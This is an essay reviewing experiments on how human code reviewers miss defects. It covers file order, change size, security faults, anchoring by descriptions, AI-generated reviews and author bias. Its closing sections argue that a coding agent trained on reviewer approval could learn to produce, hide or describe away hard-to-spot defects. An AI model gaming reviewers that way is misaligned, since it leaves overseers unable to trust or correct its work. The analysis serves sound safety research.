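Reviewers may comment more on maintainability because they pay more attention to it, or because the code has more maintainability problems than faults. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of problem in the same changes, asking people to review them as they normally would, and comparing the two detection rates, but none of the studies that sorted findings did this. Similar rates would mean that the mix of comments mostly reflects the mix of problems in the code. A much higher rate for maintainability problems would mean that reviewers overlook faults in favour of maintainability.

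Project records offer a weaker test. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) examined 11,736 reviews from Qt. Reviewers mostly raised maintainability issues, both in files that later turned out to be defective and in clean files. We would expect this if reviewers were overlooking faults. But a file that later proves defective may have been sound when it was reviewed, and the reviewers may already have had other faults in it fixed.

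*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test, though it was designed to find out whether reviewers do better if they read the tests before the production code, which is the code that does the program's work. In the experiment, 92 participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed one or two changes to a small Java project. Together, the two changes contained nine functional defects and five maintainability issues.

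In the production code, reviewers found 28 to 33% of the functional defects, depending on what they saw first, but only 8 to 21% of the maintainability issues. In the tests, too, they found a larger share of the functional defects than of the maintainability issues. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers paid attention mainly to style.

But Spadini and colleagues did not set out to compare faults with maintainability issues, and five maintainability issues are too few to represent all such problems. The odds of spotting one in the production code were about 17 times higher in one change than in the other, so a different choice of issues could easily have reversed the result. The review tool also kept reminding people to look for both kinds, and reviewers without that reminder might put less effort into finding faults.

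Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues, more of them maintainability issues than functional defects, in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Those who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the issues. The type of issue had no statistically significant effect on whether reviewers found it, but the margins of error were so wide that the study could have missed a large difference in either direction. The developers read whole programs, so the experiment did not test whether functional defects are harder to see when a reviewer has only the diff.

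## Experiments with planted defects

Experimenters who plant defects know how many there are to find, so they can measure detection rates without estimating how many errors went unnoticed. For example, if 34 of 56 reviewers find a planted fault, its detection rate is 61%. Experimenters can also randomly assign reviewers to different versions of a task, so any difference between the groups comes from either the versions or chance.

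The rate covers only the defects that the experimenters know about. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, planted 19 defects in real changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. They also counted three defects that they had found in the changes beforehand, but there could be others that nobody has noticed.

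### The cost in realism

Some features of these experiments make defects easier to find than in everyday review. One of the changes that Baum and colleagues used had ten defects in 233 lines, and a participant remarked on being "rarely exposed to code that bad". A reviewer who has already found three faults has good reason to keep looking. The participants also knew to look only for faults affecting correctness, and to report anything suspicious even if they weren't sure. People who finish a long online experiment are probably keener or better than average, too. Only 50 of the 92 people who completed a short warm-up review finished the experiment, and those who dropped out had done worse in the warm-up.

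Other features of these experiments make defects harder to find. Reviewers usually know the program and can ask the author about it, but these participants read unfamiliar code and had nobody to ask. They also had less reason to look carefully, because a missed fault harmed nobody.

The detection rate in an experiment could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in everyday review. Comparisons between two conditions in the same experiment are more reliable, because both groups worked under the same artificial circumstances.

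### File position

Review tools such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically, and many people read them in that order. In slides for a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews. In almost 40% of their moves between files, they went to the next file on the list.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the order of files affects what reviewers find. They began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, but only 26,685 of those pull requests had a review comment from a person. Among pull requests with up to ten files, later files drew fewer comments. The pattern remained after they allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests. Test files often come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments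 anyway.

Fewer comments on later files don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more defects there. A reviewer may point out a problem once, in the first file where it occurs, and expect the author to fix it everywhere. Fregnan and colleagues read 100 pull requests to check for this and found such comments in eight. Later files might also contain fewer defects for a reason the study didn't measure.

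They therefore asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change made up of five short files. The participants didn't know that the first and last files each contained a planted defect. For about half the participants, the experimenters swapped these two files and renamed them so that the list stayed in alphabetical order.

One defect was a corner case, a mistake at the boundary of a rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. The online shop had the same kind of defect, charging for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The other defect was a missing "break". In Java, a "switch" statement jumps to the instructions for one case, such as one country, and "break" makes the program leave the statement. Without it, the program continued into the next case and doubled the shipping charge for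 customers in the UK.

Participants were much more likely to find the corner case when its file came first:

| Position of the corner-case file | Found | Missed | Probability of finding it | Odds of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 22 | 34 ÷ 56 = 61% | 34 ÷ 22 = 1.55 |
| Last | 18 | 32 | 18 ÷ 50 = 36% | 18 ÷ 32 = 0.56 |

Fregnan and colleagues report this as "64% lower odds", which here corresponds to a probability about 41% lower. Odds are successes divided by failures, whereas probability is successes divided by all attempts. The odds of finding the defect fell from 1.55 to 0.56, while the probability fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points. If the probability had fallen by 64%, only 11 of the 50 people who saw the file last would have found the defect, instead of 18. The two measures nearly agree for rare events but differ more as events become more common.

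For the missing break, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. When its file came first, 26 of 50 participants (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as no effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with a detection rate from 10 percentage points lower to 28 points higher when the file comes first.

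They suggest that position matters less for a missing `break` because people can spot this familiar pattern without understanding the code. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, and may have less energy for this by the last file. That is plausible, but the gap between the two effects (25 points and 9) could be due to chance, and two defects are too few to test the idea.

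On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Over 70% didn't think a file's position had affected whether they found the defects, so reviewers probably won't correct for it unprompted.

### Change size and non-local defects

Project records can't show whether long changes make reviewers miss more defects or just contain more of them. Baum and colleagues came close to settling this by planting the same type of defect in a short change and a long one. Their 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, each reviewed a small change and then two large ones in random order. The table gives averages, with the last four rows calculated from the paper's figures.

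| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Known defects (non-local) | 3 (1) | 9 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Lines read per hour | about 220 | about 1,230 | about 520 |
| Detection rate, all defects | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Detection rate, local defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Detection rate, non-local defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |

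The overall figures compare different defects, and those in the small change may have been easier to find. Baum and colleagues therefore compared defects of a single type, swapped arguments. A function expects its inputs, or arguments, in a fixed order. If other code supplies two of them in the wrong order, the program may still run but do the wrong thing. This defect is non-local because the reader has to compare the line that uses the function with the function's definition elsewhere.

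In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found the swapped arguments. Large change A contained two defects of this type, and 19 of the same participants (38%) found the first and 16 (32%) found the second. Of the 25 participants who reviewed change A right after the small change, ten found the swap in the small change but missed the first one in change A, and none found the first one in change A but missed the swap in the small change.

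This is better evidence than the project records, because the number of defects is known and the same people reviewed both changes. The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed, but probably not much. Participants found about as many of the swaps in change A whether it was their first or second large review.

The large changes were both longer and more complex than the small one, so the experiment can't show how much each difference affected the reviewers. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each of changes A and B, although A had twice as many lines and B had more complicated logic. Extra lines of simple code might therefore hinder reviewers less than the comparison with the small change suggests.

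Participants also chose their own pace and read the large changes much faster, so speed may explain some of the drop in detection. The number of defects found per hour also fell, from 15.7 in the small change to 9.5 in the large ones, whereas it was roughly constant at Cisco. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded people or people just put less effort into them.

They did test one possible source of overload, working memory. People use it to keep information in mind while they process something else, for example to remember a function's definition while reading the code that uses it. Forty-five participants were tested on remembering sequences of letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more non-local defects, but not more local ones.

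Memory was weakly related to the number of defects found. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.24 for non-local defects and −0.01 for local ones. Kendall's tau compares every possible pair of participants. It is 1 if the person with the better memory always finds more defects, and 0 if there is no relation. If nobody tied, a tau of 0.24 would mean that the person with the better memory found more non-local defects in 62% of pairs. The time spent on the reviews was more strongly related to the number of non-local defects found (0.44).

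Baum and colleagues found no significant difference in how much reviewers with lower and higher working memory scores got worse when they moved to a large change. If large changes were a problem mainly because they overload working memory, reviewers with lower scores should have got worse by more.

Whether non-local defects were harder to find than local ones depended on the change. In the small change, reviewers found the one non-local defect more often than the local ones, perhaps because the two pieces of code they had to compare were only a few lines apart. In change B, they found non-local defects at only about half the rate of local ones. With six non-local defects in total, the effect of distance is hard to separate from the difficulty of each defect.

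Even these were fairly mild cases, because the diff contained all the code reviewers needed. The experiment didn't test defects that nobody could find from the diff alone, like the online shop's faulty invoice. Detection rates for those could be well below the 21% in change B.

Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which reviewers saw the pieces of each large change, so that some saw related pieces together and others saw them scattered. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour in the orders the researchers expected to be better and 7.0 in the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

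### Security faults and what reviewers look for

Reviewers can also miss a fault because it doesn't look like anything they have seen before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained an ordinary corner-case bug and one of two randomly assigned security faults.

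Both security faults came from trusting user input. One version had a textbook SQL injection fault: the program copied the user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Participants could see all the code they needed to find either fault.

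In one group, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection; in the other, only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. The detection rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues write that developers were "seven times more likely" to detect it, but this is again a ratio of odds. Around half of each group found the corner-case bug, so there is no sign that one group was trying harder.

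The experimenters then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked quantity. The other 60 never found the vulnerability in their version.

No group reread the code without a warning, so some of those 20 extra finds might have come from rereading alone. Nobody found the corner-case bug on the second reading, though, which suggests that rereading alone didn't help much. But people searching for a vulnerability may also have ignored ordinary bugs.

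Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) solved this problem by giving people different instructions before they read the code for the only time. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which registered users for a web service and contained two security faults. The code wrote sensitive user data to a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

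| Instructions | Found the sensitive data in the log | Found the outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, plus a seven-item checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

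The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Its headline result, that reviewers with security instructions were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, is another odds ratio. Simply asking for a security review raised the detection rate about fifteenfold for the log and threefold for the passwords. The fifteenfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on one person in the first group.

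Random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled, so many reviewers in that group must have been able to recognise the faults. They missed the faults because they were looking for something else; one had been thinking about structure and readability. Surveys and comment counts had already suggested that reviewers find what they look for, but this experiment shows it directly.

Inattention was only part of the problem. More than half of the people given security instructions still missed the sensitive data in the log. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both covered the two faults. Several participants said they didn't know MD5 was unsafe. A checklist can remind reviewers to check how a program protects passwords, but they still have to know which methods are safe.

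The experiment had no planted bugs unrelated to security, so it can't show whether people who concentrated on security missed more of the other defects. The instruction may also have worked partly because it hinted that there was something to find. If a team put the same instruction at the top of every review, and most of the changes were harmless, reviewers might soon ignore it.

Even reviewers hired to look for security problems miss many of them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes a study of 30 people hired to review a content management system, a program for running a website. The system had seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found them all. Reviewers did poorly overall, but their results varied a lot, and neither experience nor education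 predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so some of the variation may reflect how willing people were to report a suspicion.

### More than one reviewer

A second reviewer might catch some of what the first misses. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested this in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, without planting any defects. They worked with a Lucent Technologies team that was writing a compiler for telephone switching software. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned 88 inspections to have one, two or four reviewers per session, and either one session or two separate ones.

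They didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared defect density. That comparison is more reasonable here than in the Cisco study because random assignment should have given each group code with about the same number of defects per line.

Porter and colleagues hoped to estimate the total number of defects from the overlap in what reviewers found. If two people working separately find mostly the same defects, there are probably few left. But these reviewers often found completely different ones, and the method proved unsuitable. Each person may have caught only a small share of the defects, or the lack of overlap may often have been chance, since an inspection of a typical piece of code turned up only three or four.

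Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Dividing the same number of people between two sessions made no difference either. The result for single reviewers comes from only seven inspections, because the experimenters stopped using single reviewers when they proved ineffective. Teams of four also rejected more possible defects at their meetings than pairs did, and Porter and colleagues suspect some of the rejected ones were real.

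The median change at Google has one reviewer, so the advantage of a second one matters for modern review. But the Lucent teams also met to discuss the code, and reviewers first noticed 30% of the defects at those meetings. A second reviewer who reads the diff without meeting the first might add less than a second inspector did at Lucent. In Votta's earlier study, reviewers first noticed about 5% of defects at meetings.

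The Lucent teams raised true defects, maintainability issues and false alarms in the same percentages that Siy and Votta reported in their 2001 paper. Siy and Votta both worked on the Lucent experiment, so the two papers probably describe the same inspections and shouldn't count as separate evidence for the three-to-one ratio.

### Detection rates by defect and condition

| Defect | Experiment | Higher rate | Lower rate |
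|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | Fregnan and colleagues | 61% (file first) | 36% (file last) |
| Missing break | Fregnan and colleagues | 52% (file first) | 43% (file last) |
| Swapped arguments | Baum and colleagues | 76% (31-line change) | 38% and 32% (490-line change) |
| All known defects | Baum and colleagues | 59% (31-line change) | 35% (233-line and 490-line changes) |
| SQL injection | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 81% (after a warning and a second look) | 65% (first look) |
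| Unchecked quantity | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 32% (after a warning and a second look) | 21% (first look) |
| Sensitive data in a log | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 46% (told to look for security problems) | 3% (not told) |
| Outdated password protection | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 61% (told to look for security problems) | 21% (not told) |

Averaging these rates would not show how many defects reviewers find in general, because the result would depend mainly on which defects the experimenters planted. In the 2021 experiment, 66 of the 146 participants (45%) found the security fault in their version on the first look. That combined rate greatly understates how often participants found the SQL injection and greatly overstates how often they found the unchecked quantity. A useful average would have to weight each type of defect by how often it occurs in real changes, and nobody has those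 numbers.

Experimenters also avoid defects that are very easy or very hard to find, because a defect that everyone or no one finds can't show a difference between two conditions. Fregnan and colleagues and both Braz teams ran pilot studies partly to check how hard their defects were to find, so detection rates near 50% may depend more on the choice of defect than on the reviewers.

The instructions differed too. Baum's participants knew they should look for faults, whereas Fregnan's reviewed the code as they normally would. People wrote the code in all of these experiments, so reviewers may find a different share of the defects in code written by an agent, especially if they know that an agent wrote it.

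## How descriptions and earlier comments steer reviewers

Reviewers have usually read a change's title and description before they see the diff, and they may also have seen comments from a colleague or an AI review tool. Any of these could cause anchoring, in which information seen first pulls later judgements towards it. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a paper on file order in code review, lists anchoring among the biases that could make reviewers less effective. An agent that writes its own descriptions could exploit this bias without changing any code. But most of the evidence that anchoring makes reviewers miss defects is indirect.

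### Annotated changes at Cisco

In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, the author had annotated the change beforehand. These notes to the reviewers, separate from the comments in the code, explained which files to read first and why the author had made each edit.

Reviewers found very few defects in the annotated changes. Conley, in *The Importance of First Impressions*, quotes Smart Bear's finding that the most common number was zero, but most of the sampled reviews at Cisco also found none. The density in annotated changes, however, never exceeded 30 defects per thousand lines. About a third of all reviews were above 30, going by the spread Smart Bear reported, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

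Smart Bear's summary on AgileConnection offers two explanations. Authors may notice and fix their own mistakes while explaining the code, which leaves fewer for the reviewer to find. Or the notes may lead the reviewer to check only that the code does what the author says, and not whether it should. If the shop's programmer had written "this line now includes orders of exactly 50 euros", a reviewer could confirm that without wondering where else the program makes the same comparison.

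Defect density, the number of defects the reviewer finds per 1,000 lines, can be low because the author fixed defects while writing the notes or because the reviewer missed them. Suppose a 1,000-line change starts with 40 defects. If the author fixes 30 while writing the notes and the reviewer finds half of the other 10, the density is 5. It is also 5 if the author fixes none and the reviewer finds only an eighth of the 40. Five defects remain in the first case and 35 in the second.

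Notes may also be associated with lower defect density because careful programmers are more likely to write them and to write code with fewer defects. Or a note might justify an odd-looking choice that the reviewer would otherwise have asked the author to change. Such a change would have counted as a defect at Cisco, so the note would lower the density even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

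Smart Bear read 300 annotated reviews to try to settle the matter, and concluded that authors had cleaned up their own code. Reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the program. So the notes didn't stop everyone from thinking, but a reviewer can argue about one line and still miss a fault in the next. The study doesn't report how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, which Conley wanted to know. Smart Bear's founder acknowledged in an email to Conley that the conclusion didn't come from a controlled experiment and suffered from selection bias.

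If Smart Bear was right, annotated changes had fewer defects because authors rechecked their work. A coding agent can write a fluent explanation without rechecking anything, so its annotated changes wouldn't necessarily have fewer defects.

### The missing experiment

Conley proposed a test in which some developers review a piece of code, others review the same code with the author's notes, and the number of defects each group finds is compared. No published experiment appears to have varied only the description of a pull request and counted the defects reviewers missed. Tufano and colleagues list nine earlier controlled experiments on code review. These varied factors such as the order of the files, the review tool and the presence of earlier comments, but none varied the description.

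The result of such an experiment is hard to predict, because a description can also help. Reviewers need to know what code is supposed to do before they can recognise that it does something else. The corner case in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues was a defect only because the code contradicted its documentation. If the shop's pull request had said that free delivery should apply both at the checkout and on invoices, the reviewer might have looked for the second comparison. A description that mentioned only the checkout might have kept the reviewer's attention there.

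This also depends on the description being accurate, and agents' descriptions sometimes aren't. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where AI reviewers, too, trusted misleading descriptions.

### Stated scores and ratings of code

In an experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number on the wheel influenced the estimates, although it had nothing to do with the question.

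*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) tested whether seeing a score beforehand changes how people judge code. Its 256 participants, 206 of them students, each rated how hard a short piece of Java was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Beforehand, some read that an "expert system" had rated the code 3, others read that the system had rated it 8, and the rest saw no score. The system didn't exist, and the experimenters assigned the scores at random. Half of the experimental conditions used an easy piece of code, and the other half used a hard one.

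The table combines students and professionals, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| | Told 3 | Told nothing | Told 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the easy code | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Average rating of the hard code | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

People who had seen the higher score rated the code as harder. The overall effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of the code's actual difficulty. The results for the easy code don't fit anchoring well, because people who were told 8 gave lower ratings than people who were told nothing.

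The study had too few professionals to establish Wyrich and colleagues' conclusion that the score affected students and professionals alike. Only two professionals rated the easy code after seeing an 8, and only five rated the hard code after seeing a 3.

More importantly for code review, the participants didn't have to find defects, and the instructions even said the code had no bugs. The experiment measured how readable people thought the code was, and that opinion can change without affecting how well they understand the code. An earlier experiment with 43 students, which Wyrich and colleagues summarise, suggests that this happens. The students saw a made-up score of 4 or 8 beside the code, and the two groups' average ratings differed by 1.29 standard deviations, a large effect. But the score made no detectable difference to how well they worked out what the code would output.

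In another experiment they describe, Allen and Parsons asked developers to write database queries, either from scratch or by modifying an existing query. Those who modified one were faster, but their answers were less accurate and they were more overconfident. A reviewer also starts from somebody else's solution, though these developers were writing code, not checking it.

A false score can change how readable people think code is. This could affect approval at a company like Google, where readability is one of the main things reviewers judge. This effect doesn't show that a reassuring description would hide a fault.

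### Comments from an earlier reviewer

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, did count missed bugs, but they varied an earlier reviewer's comment instead of the author's description. They worried that a comment about one kind of bug would make reviewers look for more of that kind and overlook others.

In one experiment, 85 people, most of them working programmers, each reviewed one of two short changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

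In the first change, the comment was about a missing check for null. A Java variable is null when it refers to nothing, and a program that tries to use it anyway can crash. Here the null value could come from a function's inputs, which reviewers often assume another part of the program has already checked. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case that produced a wrong result.

| Bug that reviewers still had to find | With the comment | Without it |
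|---|---|---|
| Change 1: another missing null check (same type as the comment) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: wrong result (different type) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: another wrong result (same type as the comment) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: missing null check (different type) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about null values made reviewers about five times as likely to find the second missing check. The paper's figure of 12 times is a ratio of odds. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers to look for bugs they would otherwise forget. An instruction to look for security problems had a similar effect in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

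The researchers also checked that the participants weren't unusually resistant to this kind of influence. After the review, they briefly showed participants words containing the letter T and asked whether T was more common in English words than other letters. About 70% overestimated how common it was, as people had in the original psychology experiment.

The comments clearly didn't stop reviewers from finding other bugs, but they may have distracted them a little. In both changes, reviewers who saw the comment were somewhat less likely to find the other type of bug. For the first change, the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 43 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would have found at most a trivial effect, but a drop from 82% to 67% would matter if it were real.

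The comment also correctly warned of a fault, and no reviewer saw a comment that wrongly approved part of the code. These comments made reviewers more suspicious, but an author's description could make them less suspicious because it usually presents the change as correct.

Some participants said they missed a corner case because they assumed the tests covered it. The tests came with the change, as they usually do in a pull request, so they may have falsely reassured participants much as a description could. The experiment didn't vary the tests, so it can't show how often this happened.

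Records of real reviews also hint that reviewers influence one another. Spadini and colleagues cite a study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of changes to two open-source systems. The study linked how prone a change was to defects with how often its reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers, though other factors mattered more. But reviewers can agree without influencing one another, because they have read the same code.

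### Starting from an AI-written review

A full review from an AI tool gives people much more to react to than a single comment does. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review short programs with planted issues, and compared three conditions with 24 reviews in each. Developers either worked without help, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted issue and that the experimenters falsely said was generated automatically.

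| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
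| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept most of its points and added fewer of their own. The review redirected their attention, so they tended to comment on the same places as GPT-4, while developers without help, as a group, commented on a wider range of lines.

Their final reviews were longer but did not include a larger share of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the extra ones that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The reviewers therefore reported more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones.

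The lack of improvement is surprising because GPT-4 had already identified 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had still found half of the issues themselves, and the two sets had overlapped only by chance, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of the issues (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). They contained 50%, which suggests that developers searched less once they had a list. However, GPT-4 may mostly have found easy issues that developers would have found anyway, in which case the total could have stayed at about 50% even if they searched as hard as before.

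The experiment was also small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had too few participants. In the paper's estimate, reviewers had almost the same odds of finding a planted issue with and without GPT-4's review, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. If reviewers found 50% of the issues without GPT-4's review, they could find anywhere from 33% to 67% with it.

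Developers who received the complete review kept nearly everything in it. This is reasonable when the review is right, but it doesn't show what they would have done with one that looked just as thorough but left out the worst fault. Neither kind of AI review made developers significantly faster, slower or more confident. The experiment didn't ask them to approve or reject the code, so it can't show whether an AI review makes approval more likely. GPT-4 is several generations old. A better tool would leave fewer faults for people to find, though they might also rely on it more.

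Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. Conley had suggested the same for comments from other people. Spadini and colleagues saw no reason to hide earlier comments, because that would also remove useful reminders. The Tufano and Spadini experiments don't necessarily conflict. A single comment doesn't look like a complete review, but a reviewer might take a list of nine issues for one and so have less reason to keep searching.

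### The name on the change

Reviewers also see who wrote a change. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) summarises several studies of how this affects them. In one, Ford and others tracked reviewers' eye movements and found that they looked at the author's picture, name and contribution history more than they later reported.

Huang and others changed the stated author of the same pull request. Reviewers were more likely to reject it if they believed a woman or an automated bug-fixing program had written it than if they believed a man had. They said that gender hadn't influenced them, but admitted to distrusting the program. Some complained that the code attributed to the program was too complex and hard to understand, although a person had written it.

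Because the code was the same, the experiment is good evidence that the stated author can change a reviewer's decision. It doesn't show that reviewers who distrust the author find more defects, since they may just reject more changes, good and bad alike. In that case, a coding agent would earn less reward overall but wouldn't gain anything by making its faults harder to see. The experiment also predates today's coding agents, so reviewers may now react differently to an automated author.

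Reviewers may favour authors they know. In the survey *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025), 65.4% of respondents described maintainers of open-source projects unfairly favouring people they knew. This was the most common bias reported, but the survey didn't measure whether the favoured changes were worse. Some leniency could be justified if the author has a record of good work. A study of Google by Murphy-Hill and others linked unnecessary conflict in reviews to the author's gender, ethnicity and age. That study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment with changed names.

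### Prototypes meant to reduce bias

*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes mock-ups of review tools intended to counter confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that one is already right) and decision fatigue (the decline in judgement after making many decisions). One mock-up offered advice on writing comments, and another had a form with space for several solutions to a problem. In the first test, every participant filled in the form but suggested only one solution.

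A third mock-up used the author's notes to guide reviewers through the change, so that tired or inexperienced reviewers wouldn't skip anything. Nobody in the first test skipped a change, but Jetzen and colleagues noted that the guide could bias what reviewers wrote. This guide is essentially the same practice as the annotations at Cisco, and its effect is just as uncertain. Only eight people tested the prototypes, and the tests measured ease of use, not whether the prototypes reduced bias or helped anyone find more defects.

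Alebachew and Brown propose detecting bias during a review by tracking where reviewers look, but they haven't yet reported results. They describe an earlier attempt that used eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity to detect bias in people reading opinions. Its best model was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common answer.

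## Why training on approval could favour defects that reviewers miss

In the planted-defect experiments, reviewers found some defects about three times as often as others. An agent trained on their approval would often lose reward for the defects that are easier to find but rarely for the harder ones, so it would have a much weaker incentive to stop introducing the harder ones. Under some conditions, training could even make those defects more common.

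### What a repair earns

Suppose reviewers approve every sound change and reject a faulty one only when they catch its defect, which they do with probability *p*. They therefore approve a faulty change with probability 1 − *p*. Repairing the defect raises that probability to 1, a gain of *p*.

If reviewers detect 60% of one kind of defect and 20% of another, repairing a defect of the first kind raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and repairing one of the second kind raises it by 20. Training on approval therefore rewards the first repair three times as much, even if the second defect would do far more damage. These detection rates are invented, but they are close to those that Braz and colleagues measured for their two security faults.

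Suppose an agent submits 100 faulty changes, 50 with a defect that reviewers catch easily and 50 with one that is harder to catch. If reviewers approve 20 of the first group and 40 of the second, two thirds of the 60 approved changes contain the defect that is harder to catch.

Real reviewers also reject some sound changes. If they turn down one change in ten for reasons unrelated to the defect, both gains shrink by a tenth and the ratio is still three to one. What happens after a reviewer catches a defect matters more. Often the author corrects it and the reviewer approves the new version. If that approval earns the full reward, the mistake reduces the agent's reward by almost nothing, and the agent has little incentive to avoid such defects or to make them less noticeable.

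A reviewer who reads only the diff cannot catch the online shop's faulty invoice, so its *p* is close to zero. Training on approval therefore gives the agent no incentive either to repair the fault or to leave it in.

An agent could also gain by making a defect harder to catch. For example, lowering the detection rate from 60% to 20% raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. But repairing the defect raises it by 60, and a repair always earns at least as much as hiding the defect. The concern therefore applies mainly to agents that can't reliably write sound code, or that would take much longer to learn to write it than to learn to hide defects.

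### Which faults training reinforces

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods, which reinforce an attempt only if it earned more reward than the model's average. On a given task, training therefore reinforces a faulty change only while its chance of approval, 1 − *p*, is higher than the agent's average approval rate.

The table shows this for two imaginary agents. The figures in brackets are how many percentage points the approval rate for each kind of change is above or below the agent's average.

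| Kind of change | Chance of approval | Share of a strong agent's attempts | Share of a weak agent's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100% | 80% (+8) | 10% (+36) |
| Easily caught defect | 40% | 10% (−52) | 45% (−24) |
| Hard-to-spot defect | 80% | 10% (−12) | 45% (+16) |
| Average approval rate | | 92% | 64% |

Training discourages both easy-to-spot and hard-to-spot defects in the strong agent, but it reinforces hard-to-spot defects in the weak one. The weak agent gets a higher reward for a sound change, but it produces hard-to-spot defects 4.5 times as often as sound changes. In the simplest model of training, it is initially pushed twice as strongly towards hard-to-spot defects as towards sound code.

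Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that if a model is much more likely to produce a mediocre output than the best one, training can leave it producing almost only the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. In one simulation, the best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and everything else earned −1. The model settled on the mediocre output first, and it stayed there longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output also earned −1, the model moved directly to the best one. Training could stall in the same way on a defect that passes review 80% of the time, even though sound code always earns more.

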